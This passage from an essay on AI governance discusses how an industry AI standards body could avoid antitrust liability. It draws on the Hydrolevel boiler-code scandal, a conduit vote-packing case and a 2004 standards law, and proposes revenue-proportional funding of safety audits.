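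An AI body without a government supervisor could reduce the risk by publishing test results and letting each insurer, hospital or cloud company decide for itself whether to deal with a developer that failed. Browser makers already decide individually whether to trust a certificate issuer, and this carries much less legal risk than a joint boycott.

### Safeguards for standards bodies

*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) recommends that standards committees balance interested parties equally and that members fully disclose their interests. Companies can gain a lot from having an employee on a committee. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping an employee named James because of his skill in getting code bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and linked this to the company's market share of more than 70 per cent.

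Disclosure has to apply to individual decisions as well as membership. ASME knew where James worked but not that he had helped write the question. Hardin should never have answered a letter he had helped draft. After the scandal, ASME began publishing technical questions about its codes along with its replies. The extra scrutiny exposed a few mistakes, which ASME corrected.

Balanced committees can fail to protect competitors if a company can pack the final vote. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit paid for about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued one of the steel companies, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company wasn't immune from antitrust liability.

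A standard is also harder to misuse if it specifies a result and leaves the design open. The boiler code specified the water level at which the fuel had to stop, a requirement Hydrolevel's probe could meet. Hardin's letter effectively turned that requirement into a rule against time delays. An AI standard could likewise limit how much a model may help an untrained person make a weapon, and let developers choose how to stay below the limit. Open-weight developers might still fail to meet it, since users can remove safeguards from a downloaded model, but they would fail because of a measured danger.

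A 2004 act of Congress gives standards bodies a reason to adopt fair procedures. A body that notifies the government of its work can avoid triple damages if it is open, balances the interests involved, decides by consensus and offers due process and appeals. The companies that take part don't get this protection. The planned authority might qualify if it gave enough influence to people outside its three founders, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for their own conduct.

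These procedures do nothing about fixed costs. California partly avoids that problem by applying the main duties in its frontier AI law only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An industry body could instead charge its members in proportion to revenue and pay for the audits itself. In the earlier example, the six audits cost $12 million in total, of which each small developer would pay about $19,000 and the large one about $11.9 million. Since the large developer's own audit would cost only $2 million, its willingness to pay that much would be fairly good evidence that it wanted the audits for safety.
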